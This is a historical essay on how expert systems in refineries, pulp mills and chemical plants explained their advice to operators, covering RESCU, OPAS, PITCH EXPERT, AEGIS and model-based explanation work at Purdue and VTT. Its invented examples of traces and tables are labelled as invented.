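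If RESCU had combined these factors as MYCIN did, two rules supporting the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b* would give a combined certainty of *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). For example, one rule might support a faulty meter at 0.6 because the previous batch also came out short although it used a different delivery of alcohol. A second might support it at 0.3 because nobody has calibrated the meter for six months. Together they would give 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72. If the only evidence for damp alcohol were a supplier's certificate showing a water content close to the limit, and this supported damp alcohol at 0.4, the program would rank the meter first.

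An operator cannot contribute much without seeing the evidence behind the recommendation to add 0.2 tonnes. After seeing it, the operator may remember that the driver unloaded the alcohol in heavy rain. None of the rules covers that, and it would change what the operator does about the next batch.

Leitch and Kraft list "a justification for its recommendations" among the things RESCU had to provide, along with the prediction of quality and estimates of instrument error. Explanation was therefore part of RESCU's specification, but this is weaker evidence than a description of operators using it. By "justification" they may have meant only a rule trace, which RESCU could have produced from its rules and time-stamped data. Linkens describes RESCU's model of the process as shallow, so its explanations probably contained little chemistry.

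*Selected Poplog Applications*, a booklet from Integral Solutions Limited, the company that sold the programming system used for RESCU, describes the operator interface as one of several programs that ran side by side and exchanged data. Other programs handled inference, communication with the plant, and batches and blends. Linkens reports that the project's conclusions emphasised early prototyping and the need for a well-designed interface between people and the program. Linkens does not say that the interface gave trouble, but it may have, since teams do not usually emphasise what went smoothly.

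### Level with the best operators

Leitch and colleagues evaluated RESCU extensively and found its performance comparable to that of the best operators and considerably better than the standard operating procedures. Its advantage over the procedures is plausible because a program that estimates the quality of raw materials can allow for variation between deliveries, which a fixed procedure cannot do. Its similar performance to the best operators suggests that they had little to gain from its recommendations beyond a second opinion. Less experienced operators, and anyone working when the best ones were off duty, had more to gain.

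An operator could accept COOKER's advice because it agreed with the approved way of running the plant. But RESCU was most valuable when it departed from the standard procedure, and an operator then needed a reason to believe that its advice was better. The uncertainty about RESCU's justifications therefore matters more.

Integral Solutions Limited gives a slightly more modest assessment, describing RESCU as a prototype whose advice, over six months of operation, was at a level "approaching" that of the most skilled plant supervisor. The weaker wording is notable because the company had an interest in a good result. The people who evaluated RESCU had also worked on it. Still, the evidence is better than for most systems of the period because it includes a comparison with people doing the same job. It does not show whether the explanations helped, since a program can choose good recipes without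 explaining them. It is not clear whether ICI kept using RESCU after the six months.

### COGSYS

Systems Designers treated RESCU as the first stage of a larger project and looked for about 30 partners to turn it into a general product, COGSYS. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that each partner would contribute between £10,000 and £15,000, and that the COGSYS club would buy the rights to the research from the RESCU club. RESCU's chairman, Dick Peebles, was head of research and development at the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant. He had high hopes for such systems but would not promise to use one there, "because we don't know if the technology will work yet". This suggests that the demonstration his club had just paid for, a quality-control program at a single detergent plant, had not convinced him.

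The COGSYS project started in 1987 with 35 companies and took three years. *A real-time expert system for industrial environments* (Burras, 1992) describes its two final demonstrations. One supported decisions at a British Gas production plant in Solihull, and the other helped to control quality in making laminated plastic bottles at CMB Technology in Wantage. Integral Solutions Limited mentions "live applications" at British Gas and Metal Box, a packaging company that had become part of CMB, so these are probably the same two sites. If so, the product reached the market with little record of use beyond the project's own demonstrations.

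British Gas, Systems Designers (by then SD-Scicon) and a company owned by Salford University formed COGSYS Limited in 1990 to sell RESCU's successor, with British Gas as the majority shareholder. Tech Monitor listed alarm analysis, data checks and the use of past records to maintain quality among the software's capabilities. Neither that report nor Integral Solutions Limited's description mentions explanations. RESCU's designers had listed justification as a requirement, but the people describing the new software to buyers evidently did not think it a selling point.

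The users' club was still meeting at the start of 2000. Process Engineering's *Send for an EXPERT* (2000) reports on a meeting at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory near Preston run by BNFL. The members discussed several kinds of expert system, including one that BNFL used in a unit that assembled fuel bundles. It compared the unit's data with a database of earlier faults, rather than reasoning from rules, and showed the operator the closest matches in order of probability, with the cause and remedy for each. Its developers had designed it before they knew what the plant would look like or what might go wrong there, so they could not have written a standard procedure as COOKER's designers had. If no earlier fault came close, the operator could enter the new one with its cause and remedy, and the program would offer that entry as an explanation the next time something similar happened.

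## Reasons given on request in OPAS and PITCH EXPERT

OPAS, the Operator Advisor System, was a prototype that Chevron built for its refinery in Richmond, California, and described in 1990. PITCH EXPERT, developed in Canada from 1988 to 1992, advised engineers at pulp mills on sticky deposits. Both programs gave reasons when the user asked, many of them written in advance. Their users had more time than an operator in the middle of an upset. Chevron intended OPAS for training and improving everyday operation, and a session with PITCH EXPERT could last more than an hour.

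### Coaching instead of surveillance

In *Expert System Trains, Advises Process Operators* (1990), Touchstone, Blackwell and colleagues, who worked for Chevron, distinguish two ways of using an expert system in a plant. One is to automate what they call sentry chores, which are detecting, diagnosing and announcing faults, as FALCON had attempted to do at DuPont. Each chore is simple, but there are a great many, and the program has to model the process in detail and keep its conclusions up to date. Touchstone and colleagues thought this approach led to long, expensive projects that required powerful computers and specialist staff.

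They called the other approach on-line coaching. Its designers start with the decisions operators have to make and work down to the data each decision needs. The program then models an experienced operator, which they considered much easier than modeling the equipment.

Coaching was meant to solve a different problem from FALCON's. Operators differed in experience and developed personal styles, so the way a unit ran could change with every shift, along with product quality and costs. Chevron wanted OPAS to work like a football team's playbook, teaching every operator the same responses to the same situations. The cost comparison is therefore a little unfair to surveillance systems, since a coach is cheaper partly because a person or another system still has to notice the faults.

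### From a snapshot to advice

Chevron installed the prototype on the gas recovery section of the refinery's lubricating oil plant. This section is a series of distillation columns that separate light gases. The process was well understood, and experienced operators were available to consult. OPAS ran on an Apple Macintosh in HyperCard, a program that let beginners build linked screens of information. A cable connected the Macintosh to the plant's monitoring computer, which did all the calculations on the live data.

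To explain how OPAS worked, Touchstone and colleagues use a different unit, the catalytic cracker. A cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a powdered catalyst. Carbon collects on the catalyst, and a vessel called the regenerator burns it off with air. OPAS would have handled the regenerator in four steps:

1. *Take a snapshot.* The program collects the current figures for four variables: oxygen, carbon dioxide, the carbon left on the regenerated catalyst, and the regenerator's temperature.
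2. *Turn each figure into a word.* The word is usually "High", "Ok" or "Low", depending on where the figure lies in the variable's range.
3. *Form a pattern.* The program puts the words together in a fixed order. One possible result is "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi".
4. *Look up the advice.* The program searches its knowledge base for advice that matches the pattern.

The screen showed the pattern as a table with the measured value, the word, the limiting condition and the trend for each variable. With invented figures, it might look like this:

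| Variable | Value | Word | Limit | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen in the flue gas | 0.4% | Lo | at least 1.0% | falling slowly |
| Carbon dioxide | 15.8% | Ok | at least 14.0% | steady |
| Carbon on regenerated catalyst | 0.06% | Ok | at most 0.10% | steady |
| Regenerator temperature | 732 °C | Hi | at most 720 °C | rising slowly |

Chevron's designers believed that operators had lost some of their feel for the plant when digital displays replaced dials and pen recorders in control rooms. The trend column was meant to help restore that feel.

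Touchstone and colleagues count 60 possible descriptions in this example. Three words for each of four variables would make 81 descriptions, so some variables probably had more or fewer than three words. The conversion to words that they describe is simpler than fuzzy logic, though they use that name for it. In fuzzy logic, a temperature of 719 °C could be partly "Ok" and partly "High", while OPAS appears to have given each figure one word. Because the table also showed the measured values, an operator could still see that a temperature was only just over the limit.

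Each piece of advice had to include a synopsis of the situation, instructions and supporting reasons. An invented entry for "Lo, Ok, Ok, Hi" might read:

```
Situation:     More carbon than usual is reaching the regenerator.
               Burning it uses up the oxygen and adds heat.

Instructions:  Cut the recycled heavy oil by 10%.
               Check the oxygen again in 20 minutes.

Reasons:       Heavy oil leaves the most carbon on the catalyst.
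               With less carbon to burn, the oxygen will recover
               and the temperature will fall. Extra air would also
               raise the oxygen, but it could burn leftover carbon
               monoxide and make the regenerator hotter still.
```

The last sentence explains why the obvious remedy might be wrong. The trace for the flooded distillation column gave no such justification. OPAS also had little need for a trace. It went from the pattern to the advice in one step, so the table of values and words already showed its reasoning.

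### The limits of prepared reasons

A person had written each OPAS justification for a particular situation, so the system had none for situations that nobody had foreseen. The number of possible situations grows quickly with the number of variables. An experienced operator and an engineer can write sixty entries in a few weeks, but ten variables, each described by one of three words, would make 59,049 patterns. OPAS kept the number down by dividing the variables into small related groups, but advice for one group cannot easily take account of another. For example, cutting the recycled oil might be right for the regenerator, but the tank that receives the surplus might be full.

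Swartout's warning about canned text applies here, but less strongly than in most programs, because the instructions and reasons belonged to the same entry and anybody who changed one would probably see the other. Changing the limits that defined the words was riskier. If an engineer raised the temperature limit from 720 to 735 °C, the program would show the entry at different temperatures, but nothing would prompt the engineer to reread it.

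When OPAS had no advice for a pattern, it told the operator, who could then add some. Operators could also record a side effect they discovered after following the advice, and the program would include it the next time. In the example, an operator might add that cutting the recycle sends more heavy oil to storage. DuPont had an engineer review such comments, but Touchstone and colleagues do not describe a review. Without one, one operator's mistake could become part of the advice given to everyone. Honeywell advertises a control-room assistant based on machine learning that shows operators only advice approved by an expert or senior operator.

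### Advice only when asked

OPAS displayed advice only when the operator requested it, because its designers believed this was the best way to give advice. This prevented nuisance announcements, which had troubled both DuPont and Monsanto, but it also meant that OPAS could not warn an operator who had not noticed a problem.

The designers may have been presenting a technical limitation as an advantage. HyperCard was too slow to check the whole plant periodically or to work in the background, so OPAS could examine only the part that the operator had chosen to display. It would have had to wait for a request whatever the designers believed about advice. Another refinery program worked in a similar way on better equipment. *First application of artificial intelligence for corrosion control in the petroleum industry* describes an adviser on corrosion that Sun's Yabucoa refinery installed in its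 crude oil unit. The adviser analysed conditions in real time, and the chief operator could call it up on the control room console.

The main aim of the prototype was to teach the fundamentals of gas recovery. Operators could also run OPAS in a simulation mode, away from the live process, to practise dangerous or rare situations and compare their responses with its advice. Chevron expected trained operators to handle the common situations eventually without it. Reasons mattered because an operator who knows why the advice works can adapt it to an exception. For example, if the recycled oil is already at zero, the operator can't follow advice to cut it, but one who has read the reasons knows that the aim is to reduce carbon and can look for another way, such as a lighter feed.

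This aim would have made OPAS hard to judge by how often people used it. An operator might stop asking the program for advice because they had learned everything in it, or because they thought it was worthless.

### What became of OPAS

When the description appeared in February 1990, Chevron had built and checked a working system but had not formally commissioned it. Touchstone and colleagues report no trials with operators.

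The Canadian government study *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology to Increase Productivity, Quality and Energy Efficiency* (Szladow, 1995) catalogued 177 systems in heavy industry, only nine of them in oil and gas. Its entry for OPAS names Chevron's Richmond refinery as the user and lists better management of expertise and better performance by inexperienced operators under "reported benefits". The entry is not evidence that OPAS went into regular use. Its only reference is the 1990 article, which had presented the management of expertise as a potential benefit and better performance as the purpose of the system, and it gives the hardware as a PC instead of a Macintosh.

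Chevron continued to budget for expert systems. Parino's slides, *ChevronTexaco Refining CommonView Project*, show simulation and expert systems as one of four areas in a refinery automation budget of about $12 million for 2001, but do not mention OPAS.

An account of operator training at Richmond suggests that OPAS had disappeared by the early 2020s at the latest. Control Global's *Chevron rebuilds operator competency with new OTS program* (2026) reports a talk by Israel Leon, who trains the refinery's console operators. Before a four-year rebuild, the refinery's training simulators crashed constantly, and fewer than 20 percent of operators used them. New operators mostly learned by sitting at a live console and waiting for something to happen. Leon attributed 87 percent of the costly mistakes he reviewed to lack of training. OPAS was supposed to solve a similar problem, so Leon would probably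 have mentioned an on-line coach if the operators had still had one.

### An adviser for pulp mills

PITCH EXPERT is a better source of evidence about explanation, because many people used it and its developers could see what they did. It dealt with pitch problems in kraft mills, which make pulp by cooking wood chips in alkali and sulfide. Pitch, the sticky resin in wood, collects on the equipment with other materials until pieces break off and leave specks of dirt in the pulp, which the mill then has to sell at a discount. The developers estimated that this cost Canadian mills $80 million a year.

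The causes of pitch problems include the species of wood, how long the mill has stored it, poor washing, and the additives that mills use to control other problems. An expert at Paprican, the Canadian pulp and paper industry's research institute, had worked on pitch for about 20 years and spent much of his time on visits teaching mill staff. Many mills were in remote places and had a high turnover of engineers. Paprican and a computing research centre in Montreal put his knowledge into a program of about 1,200 rules, at a cost of roughly $2.5 million.

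The users were mainly process engineers at the mills. From July 1992 they connected to the program by modem and typed their answers to its questions. They could answer "unknown", or answer "later" and save the session if they needed to run a test first. By March 1993, staff at 80 percent of Canada's kraft mills had used it. The mills had already paid for the program through their membership of Paprican, so this use was a sign of interest more than commitment. In the longer term, about half the users returned at least once a month.

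### How PITCH EXPERT shortened its explanations

PITCH EXPERT questioned its user, as MYCIN had, so the WHY command was useful again. Stored entries for each question explained what it meant, how to find the answer, and why the answer mattered for controlling pitch. The reply to WHY could therefore contain a real justification, as the reasons in OPAS could.

Explanations of conclusions worked differently. Whenever a line of reasoning reached a conclusion about a possible cause, the program made a short record of the evidence. One of the developers' examples concerns defoamer, a chemical that suppresses foam but can end up in the deposits:

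```
Line of reasoning:  The wood is aspen.
                    The wood is not fully seasoned.
                    So serious foaming is likely.
                    So the mill is likely to be using
                    too much defoamer.
```

Evidence record:    Problem:    too much defoamer
                    Source:     wood species
                    Weight:     4
                    Certainty:  likely
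```

The weight represented how reliable the source was. A separate part of the program collected all the records about each problem, divided them into evidence for and against, and added up each side. The user first saw a ranked list of conclusions. If the user asked why about one of them, the program showed a few lines for each record, giving the source and what it indicated. A second request could produce the complete chain of rules and facts.

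The short version is easy to read, but in this example it leaves out the foam, which physically links the wood to the defoamer, and the seasoning, without which the rule would not have applied. An engineer new to the industry would learn that the species of wood was related to the defoamer, but would need the full chain, or some knowledge of aspen, to see how. The program's recommendations were better explained. One advised the mill to improve its washers and added that this would reduce the resin, soaps and other materials that could form deposits.

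The records were especially useful when the evidence conflicted. In another of the developers' examples, a deposit contained 29.8 percent defoamer, which made it almost certain that the mill was using too much. But the reported feed rate was only 0.2 kilograms per ton of pulp, which made overuse almost impossible. PITCH EXPERT marked the conflict as important and told the user to recheck the data, whereas a program that added up the evidence might have concluded only that overuse was uncertain. The record showed the two sources side by side, so the engineer knew to check the laboratory result and the feed rate first.

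### Savings at three mills

Thirteen mills took part in trials from May 1991 to April 1992 and agreed to evaluate the benefits. By October 1992 three had finished, seven were still working on it, and three had suspended the work, mostly for lack of staff or money. The three finished evaluations gave these results:

| | Mill 1 | Mill 2 | Mill 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual production (tons) | 170,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 |
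| Pulp contaminated with pitch | 5% to 1% | 2% to 0% | no significant deposits |
| Defoamer per ton of pulp | 3.8 to 2.8 kg | 4.5 to 3.0 kg | 2.7 to 1.5 kg |
| Annual saving | $420,000 | $871,000 | $593,600 |

Contaminated pulp cost Mill 1 $40 a ton, so reducing the contaminated share by four percentage points saved it $272,000 a year. Using one kilogram less defoamer per ton, at $0.88 a kilogram, saved about another $150,000. Across the three mills, roughly two-thirds of the savings came from buying less defoamer.

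These changes were measured, apart from about $54,000 of projected savings at Mill 3, and they are more specific than anything suppliers reported about G2. It is less certain that PITCH EXPERT caused all of them. The evaluations compared each mill before and after it used the program, but did not include a similar mill that had not used it. A mill in a study of pitch may also pay more attention to pitch in other ways, and the mills that finished first may have had the most to report.

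The larger claims are extrapolations. The developers expected 36 mills to save $22.4 million a year, which is close to the average of the three results multiplied by 36. They also state that savings covered development costs within six months of the program's release. The three mills alone would have needed more than a year to do this, so the savings must include estimates for other mills. Szladow repeats the reported accuracy and gives potential additive savings of more than $500,000 per mill, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since a Paprican employee sat on the study's steering committee.

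### What explanation contributed

The developers considered explanation a key factor in winning mill staff's confidence. They argued that a manager will not authorise an expensive change without a logical and concise justification. They also valued explanation for training.

The savings do not support this claim, because the trials took place before mill staff could use the program directly. Staff telephoned an intermediary at Paprican, who typed in their answers. The pitch expert then checked the results and corrected them if necessary before the institute sent them to the mill. Staff may have received some of the supporting evidence this way, but they could not type "why" themselves. In the early sessions, the program's conclusions were only 60 percent accurate, measured by agreement with the expert, although accuracy later rose to 90 percent. Some of the money the mills saved may therefore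 have been due to the expert's review.

Every session ran on one computer at Paprican, so the developers could observe how people used the program, which is stronger evidence than users' opinions. They report that users consulted the explanations heavily in most sessions. Many first-time users completed a session of well over 100 questions and asked "why" about each one. This exploratory period lasted from several weeks to several months. Engineers then entered real data from their mills and continued to consult the explanations.

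These observations show that people wanted reasons, which could only be predicted from the survey of physicians in MYCIN's day. They do not show whether the reasons changed what anyone did. The developers reported no counts of requests, did not test what the engineers had learned, and had no version without explanations for comparison. Users curious about pitch would have asked many questions whether or not the answers made them trust the recommendations. Researchers later separated these effects in controlled experiments.

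Users wanted to know which evidence supported a conclusion and how strong it was. They seldom asked how the program had combined its rules, and they showed little interest in the full chain of rules and facts, although the developers had built a facility to display it. This finding is more believable because it went against the developers' own work.

### An hour or a minute

Engineers have time to study a pitch problem. Deposits build up gradually, the same trouble may come and go, and mills often needed several weeks just to gather the data for a full diagnosis. If reading the answer to "why" takes 20 seconds, asking it about 100 questions adds a little over half an hour to the session, which is acceptable for an engineer at a desk. The question-and-answer form remained practical for programs used in this way long after the 1990s. *Expert Systems for Process Unit Troubleshooting*, a 2013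 conference abstract, describes seventeen such programs, built over seven years for catalytic crackers and other licensed processes.

In the earlier example of a stuck valve, the reflux drum would run dry before an operator could finish half an hour of questions. OPAS was quicker, since a prepared entry takes perhaps thirty seconds to read. But the operator first had to know which part of the plant to look at, and during an upset the operator often doesn't know this yet. The advice was also based on a snapshot, so if conditions were changing fast it could be out of date before the operator finished reading it. OPAS was better suited to slow problems, such as a regenerator that had been running slightly too hot since the start of the shift.

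The enthusiasm of PITCH EXPERT's users is therefore weak evidence that operators would ask for reasons during an upset. The same users' lack of interest in full traces applies more readily to the control room, because an operator with a minute is even less likely to want to read the chain of rules than an engineer with an hour to spare.

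## Explanations from procedures and plant models in AEGIS and EXTRAS

Honeywell developed the prototype AEGIS (Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System) in the 1990s to help refinery crews during upsets. OPAS and PITCH EXPERT had been too slow for this. AEGIS chose among procedures, carried out some of the steps itself and showed operators what it was doing. EXTRAS, a European project of the same decade, had a broader scheme for explaining a plant from several kinds of knowledge, but its developers applied it to a power station training simulator. Other researchers tried to generate explanations from models of how a plant works and what its parts are for.

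### The consortium and the alarm flood

In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips petrochemical plant in the United States caused losses of $1.6 billion. Honeywell had already gathered 25 customers to discuss alarms, and the accident made the subject more urgent. This led to the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium. *Managing Abnormal Situations II* (Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, 1997) lists its members as Honeywell, the US operations of seven oil companies (Amoco, BP, Chevron, Exxon, Mobil, Shell and Texaco), Nova Chemicals, two software firms (including Gensym) and three affiliated universities. The AEGIS programme cost $16.6 million, of which NIST paid about half.

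The consortium defines an abnormal situation as a disruption that the control system cannot handle and people have to correct. A catalytic cracker has about a thousand measurements and a few hundred settings. Krebsbach and Musliner (1998) report in *Applying a Procedural and Reactive Approach to Abnormal Situations in Refinery Control* that a minor incident can set off dozens of alarms, and a major incident can set off hundreds within a few seconds. A typical shift has only a console operator, a shift leader and two to five field operators, and at night there is nobody else on site to help.

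Refineries had written procedures for such events, some of them dozens of pages long, but in several plants no one had touched the binders for years. Krebsbach and Musliner (2005) report in *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries* that some trainers treated the procedures as rough guidelines, while others expected operators to follow them exactly. Some procedures that took 12 hours had only a few general steps, because operators could not agree on the best way to carry them out.

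### From alarms to goals

Bullemer and colleagues divide the work of AEGIS into six roles. Four of them form a cycle, which an invented failure of an air compressor on a catalytic cracker can illustrate:

1. *Estimate the state.* The State Estimator condenses the sensor data into a few "situations", each with a degree of certainty. Instead of forty alarms about pressures and temperatures, it reports that compressor AC-3 has probably shut down.
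2. *Set goals.* The Goal Setter works out which of the plant's goals are in danger and which to deal with first. Here the regenerator needs oxygen to burn carbon off the catalyst.
3. *Choose a procedure.* The Planner selects a way to replace the lost air. It may have one procedure for when a spare machine is available, another for small losses and several for when nobody knows the cause yet.
4. *Act and check.* The Executor carries out the steps and watches for the expected effects.

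The other two roles are the Communicator, which handles all exchanges with the crew, and the Monitor, which checks how well the rest of AEGIS is working.

A situation reported by AEGIS could be a partial diagnosis. Early in an upset, AEGIS might report only that product quality from a column had been falling for an hour. FALCON could not give partial diagnoses. The State Estimator could also base relevance on the crew's plans, reporting a liquid level as too high for an operation only if someone had planned that operation.

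As in COOKER, the goals in AEGIS gave the operator a purpose for each action. But COOKER's hierarchy described a normal batch, while AEGIS attached procedures to goals that were already in danger.

### What operators could see of the plan

The developers built the goal-setting, planning and acting parts of AEGIS with the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a program that stores procedures along with the goals they serve and the conditions under which they apply. A step in a procedure can itself be a goal, and PRS doesn't choose a method for it until it reaches that step, because conditions may have changed by then. Krebsbach and Musliner considered this correct engineering, but it left operators with little idea of what the program would do next. They feared that such a fast program would also leave people bewildered about what it had already done.

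They dealt with this by having the author of each procedure add comments for operators. A separate program took the structure of the procedure from its code and the wording from the comments, and a screen called GPEView displayed the result as soon as AEGIS selected the procedure. Krebsbach and Musliner print a typical procedure for a loss of combustion air, which might have appeared like this (the layout and the states are invented):

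```
GOAL: Respond to loss of combustion air

  done      Cut riser temperature to 930 °F
  running   Eliminate all residual feed
  waiting   Eliminate all slurry feed
  waiting   Cut main feed to 20,000 barrels/day
  waiting   Add pure oxygen, up to 30%

  [authorise]   [cancel]   [take over]
```

The AEGIS display shows the steps of a procedure before they run, so the operator can object to the fourth step while the second is still running. A MYCIN trace, by contrast, explains a conclusion after the program has reached it. The AEGIS display covers only the procedure that AEGIS has selected, though. If there are two ways to eliminate the residual feed, the operator cannot see which one AEGIS will use until it reaches that step.

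The display also gives no reason for any step, so a new operator could not learn from it why a shortage of air calls for less feed. The comments are canned text and have the weakness Swartout had pointed out, but the order of the steps is more reliable because it comes from the code.

### Sharing authority

According to Krebsbach and Musliner in *A Refinery Immobot for Abnormal Situation Management*, AEGIS's authority depended on the action. It could take some actions on its own, had to ask before taking others, and could never take certain ones, so it was neither purely advisory nor fully closed-loop. If nobody gave permission, AEGIS treated the procedure as having failed and looked for another way to reach the same goal, which might require another request. An operator who refused because the goal itself was wrong could cancel the goal.

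Compensatory actions, such as reducing the feed or adding steam, move the plant to a safe state before anyone has found the cause of the trouble, so a diagnosis cannot explain them. The reason for reducing the feed, for example, has to be that less feed is safer whatever has gone wrong, and that a small loss of production is better than a shutdown.

The operator could also take over a step, but then had to tell AEGIS when it was done. Operators strongly resisted this extra duty, and Krebsbach and Musliner concluded that operators could not be relied on to do it. Sensors could not always replace these reports. If a field operator closes a valve by hand, the temperature may not reflect it for 20 minutes, which is too long to delay the next step. A plan display is useful only if it matches what people have done, and the accuracy of this one depended on busy operators reporting the steps they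 had completed.

### Procedures that calculate

The procedure above is deliberately simple. It eliminates two of the feeds so that an inexperienced operator has only the main one to watch. Experienced operators told the developers that they would usually leave some of the residual feed in, so Krebsbach and Musliner wrote a second version with what they called a mini-model, a small calculation that balances the available oxygen against the carbon to be burned.

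The following figures are invented, and the limit of 30 percent is taken to mean the share of oxygen in the gas. The regenerator normally receives 100 units of air an hour, containing 21 units of oxygen. The compressor failure halves both:

```
oxygen lost:            21.0 - 10.5              = 10.5
pure oxygen allowed:    (0.30 x 50 - 10.5)/0.70  =  6.4
oxygen still missing:   10.5 - 6.4               =  4.1
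cut in carbon needed:   4.1 / 21.0               =  about 20%
```

The second line gives the amount of pure oxygen that brings the mixture up to 30 percent. If the residual feed produces 40 percent of the carbon, halving it is enough, and the main feed can stay the same.

The calculation saves production and contains much of the reason that the simple procedure left out. An operator can tell from these four lines that the feed has to fall because there is too little oxygen to burn its carbon, and why half is enough. The developers noted that small predictive models of parts of a refinery, with perhaps ten inputs and four outputs, could compare alternatives and show the operator the expected results, much as EPAK did for paper.

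### Tests and products

By 1998 the prototype could handle various air supply failures on a simulated catalytic cracker, using a detailed industrial simulator that refineries used to train staff. But Krebsbach and Musliner wrote that the program had less knowledge than "even a rookie" console operator. They reported that plant staff particularly liked that it automatically checked whether earlier actions had worked, which operators otherwise had to remember to do. They had no measurements of whether crews handled upsets better with AEGIS.

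Limited field tests in refineries were to follow. The 2005 paper mentions procedures that AI specialists wrote for these tests. It gives no results but describes several obstacles. Plant staff worried about who would maintain the procedures after the specialists left. Trainers and OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, expected a complete written plan that they could print and approve in advance, but AEGIS built its plan as it ran. The developers called the lack of such a document both the power of their approach and the "death-blow to the existing refinery culture". By 2005, one of the paper's two authors had left Honeywell for a university and had less reason to promote AEGIS.

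Process Engineering's *Extension for abnormality research* (2000) reported that the first phase was complete and that the work would continue for three more years. Parts of the work reached the market. Honeywell's *Effective Automation to Improve Operator Performance* (2007) dates the @sset.MAX line of products and services to 1998, and the consortium's director told Automation World, in *Managing abnormal conditions pays process dividends*, that many of its ideas had begun to appear in new Honeywell products. However, it is unclear whether any refinery bought a program that, like AEGIS, showed its plan and asked for permission.

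### Explaining from a model of causes

A plant model can supply the justification that a rule trace lacks, because it records how one quantity affects another. Suppose a cooler lowers the temperature of the feed to a reactor. Dirt has built up inside the cooler, an effect called fouling, and the reactor is making less product. A program with rules might give this trace (the example is invented, as are its figures):

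```
ADVICE: clean the feed cooler

RULE 7 fired because
   yield is more than 2 points low           [84%; normal 88%]
   reactor is more than 5 °C too hot         [204; normal 195]
   cooler outlet is more than 5 °C too hot   [158; normal 150]
   cooling water flow is normal              [100 t/h]
```

The trace lists four facts side by side. A causal model links them. In the chain below, a plus sign means that two quantities rise and fall together, and a minus sign that one falls when the other rises:

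```
fouling in the cooler
   |  -   dirt insulates the tubes
heat removed from the feed
   |  -   less cooling leaves the feed hotter
feed temperature
   |  +   hot feed heats the reactor
reactor temperature
   |  +   heat speeds up an unwanted reaction
waste formed
   |  -   feed that becomes waste cannot become product
yield
```

The program multiplies the signs of the links to find the overall effect. The product of three negative signs is negative, so more fouling means less yield. The program can also turn the links into sentences for the operator. These show what else might help. For example, extra cooling water, which nothing in the trace suggests, acts on the second quantity in the chain, so it should recover some of the yield until somebody can clean the cooler.

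The program can use the same model to find the fault. It follows the links backward from the high feed temperature to every possible cause: fouling, a low flow of cooling water, warm cooling water or a hotter supply from upstream. It then compares each cause with the measurements. Rule 7 checks only the water flow, so on a summer day when the water arrives at 31 °C instead of 25 °C, it would lead to a diagnosis of fouling even if the cooler were clean, and its trace would look as convincing as the trace of a correct diagnosis.

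Plus and minus signs cannot show which of two opposing effects is stronger. For example, if the operator has already increased the water flow, fouling and the extra water push the feed temperature in opposite directions. Determining the net effect requires equations and figures for this particular cooler.

MODEX, a prototype that Rich and Venkatasubramanian described in 1987, applied this approach to chemical plants. *Model-based reasoning for fault diagnosis* criticises earlier expert systems for relying entirely on experience, which left them unable to cope with even small changes to the plant or to diagnose unforeseen combinations of faults. MODEX instead had a library of models of common equipment, covering its faults and cause-and-effect relationships, and a description of how the units in a given plant were connected. After a change to the pipes, an engineer would in principle need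 to correct only the connections, as with G2's drawings. Its designers also wanted MODEX's reasoning to be transparent. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, reports success on test cases based on typical plants but says that research problems had to be solved before industry could use the method.

Progress was slow. Pharmaceutical Online (April 1999) wrote that Venkatasubramanian's group at Purdue University was within reach of an online program that could find the cause of a deviation and advise operators. Four years later, Venkatasubramanian and Rengaswamy (2003) wrote that dealing with abnormal events was still largely manual.

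### Explaining purposes at VTT

An explanation can justify something by its purpose as well as its cause. For example, an operator who asks why a pump is there wants to know what it is for. Pertti Huuskonen worked on such questions at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland. *Model-based explanation of plant knowledge* (Huuskonen, 1997) used means-end models, an idea of the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. These models arrange a plant in levels, with devices at the bottom, their functions above them, and the plant's goals at the top. Moving up from any item answers "why", and moving down answers "how".

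Huuskonen's prototype, called Justifier, added functions and goals to a Finnish company's program for designing power-station boilers. Asked about a feedwater pump, it could find a purpose like this:

```
Pump 1
   is part of     the pump system
   which serves   raising the feedwater pressure   (function)
   in order to    reach the required pressure      (goal)
```

Nobody had recorded a purpose for the pump itself, so the program searched upward until it found an item that had one. This meant engineers did not have to write a reason for every part. Designers could also record the reasons for their choices, such as cost, safety or a standard.

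The search works less well when a part has several purposes. A valve may regulate a gas flow in normal operation and isolate a section in an emergency, and the number of possible answers multiplies with each level. Huuskonen suggested giving each link a weight. In a model of a gas system at the CERN physics laboratory, the link from regulating the high pressure to maintaining a reserve of pressure might have a weight of 0.7, and the link to preventing overpressure only 0.3. The program would multiply the weights along each path and present the answer with the highest result first. The weights could also change with the state of the plant, since an oxygen reading that is crucial during an experiment may be irrelevant at other times. Huuskonen acknowledged that the weights had no clear definition yet.

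The models were hard to build. The model of the CERN gas system had about a dozen goals, forty functions and two hundred devices, and people disagreed about whether "maintain pressure" was a goal or a function. Different modellers produced very different models of the same system. Huuskonen thought designers should record the purposes during plant design, while they still remembered them, but projects allowed no time for this and the designers themselves would not benefit.

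VTT also tested whether such links helped people find information. Twelve people answered questions about the gas system. Four used paper manuals, four used ordinary hypertext, and four used hypertext that also had means-end links, word search and links from the control screens. Their average scores were 6.9, 6.8 and 8.2 respectively. With four people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Huuskonen judged that word search had helped most. One participant wanted to remove the means-end displays. The test did not include automatically generated explanations, so it provides little evidence about them.

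#### A model that nobody had to write

VTT's Lepo prototype avoided most of the modelling work by building its model from the control code. It explained control logic, the on-off programs that start motors and trip machines. If an operator asked why a motor had stopped, Lepo worked backward through the logic and the recorded signals to the inputs responsible. The code for a paper winder had about 1,500 signals, but nearly 90 percent of the outputs depended on fewer than 80 of them, so the search was usually manageable. To keep answers short, Lepo ignored inputs that seemed irrelevant, and Huuskonen warned that this might make it miss a real cause.

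A model derived from the controller's code cannot diverge from what the controller does, but it covers only the controller. Lepo could report that a motor stopped because a pressure switch had opened, but not why the pressure had fallen. Explaining the pressure drop requires knowledge of the process, which someone still has to put into a model.

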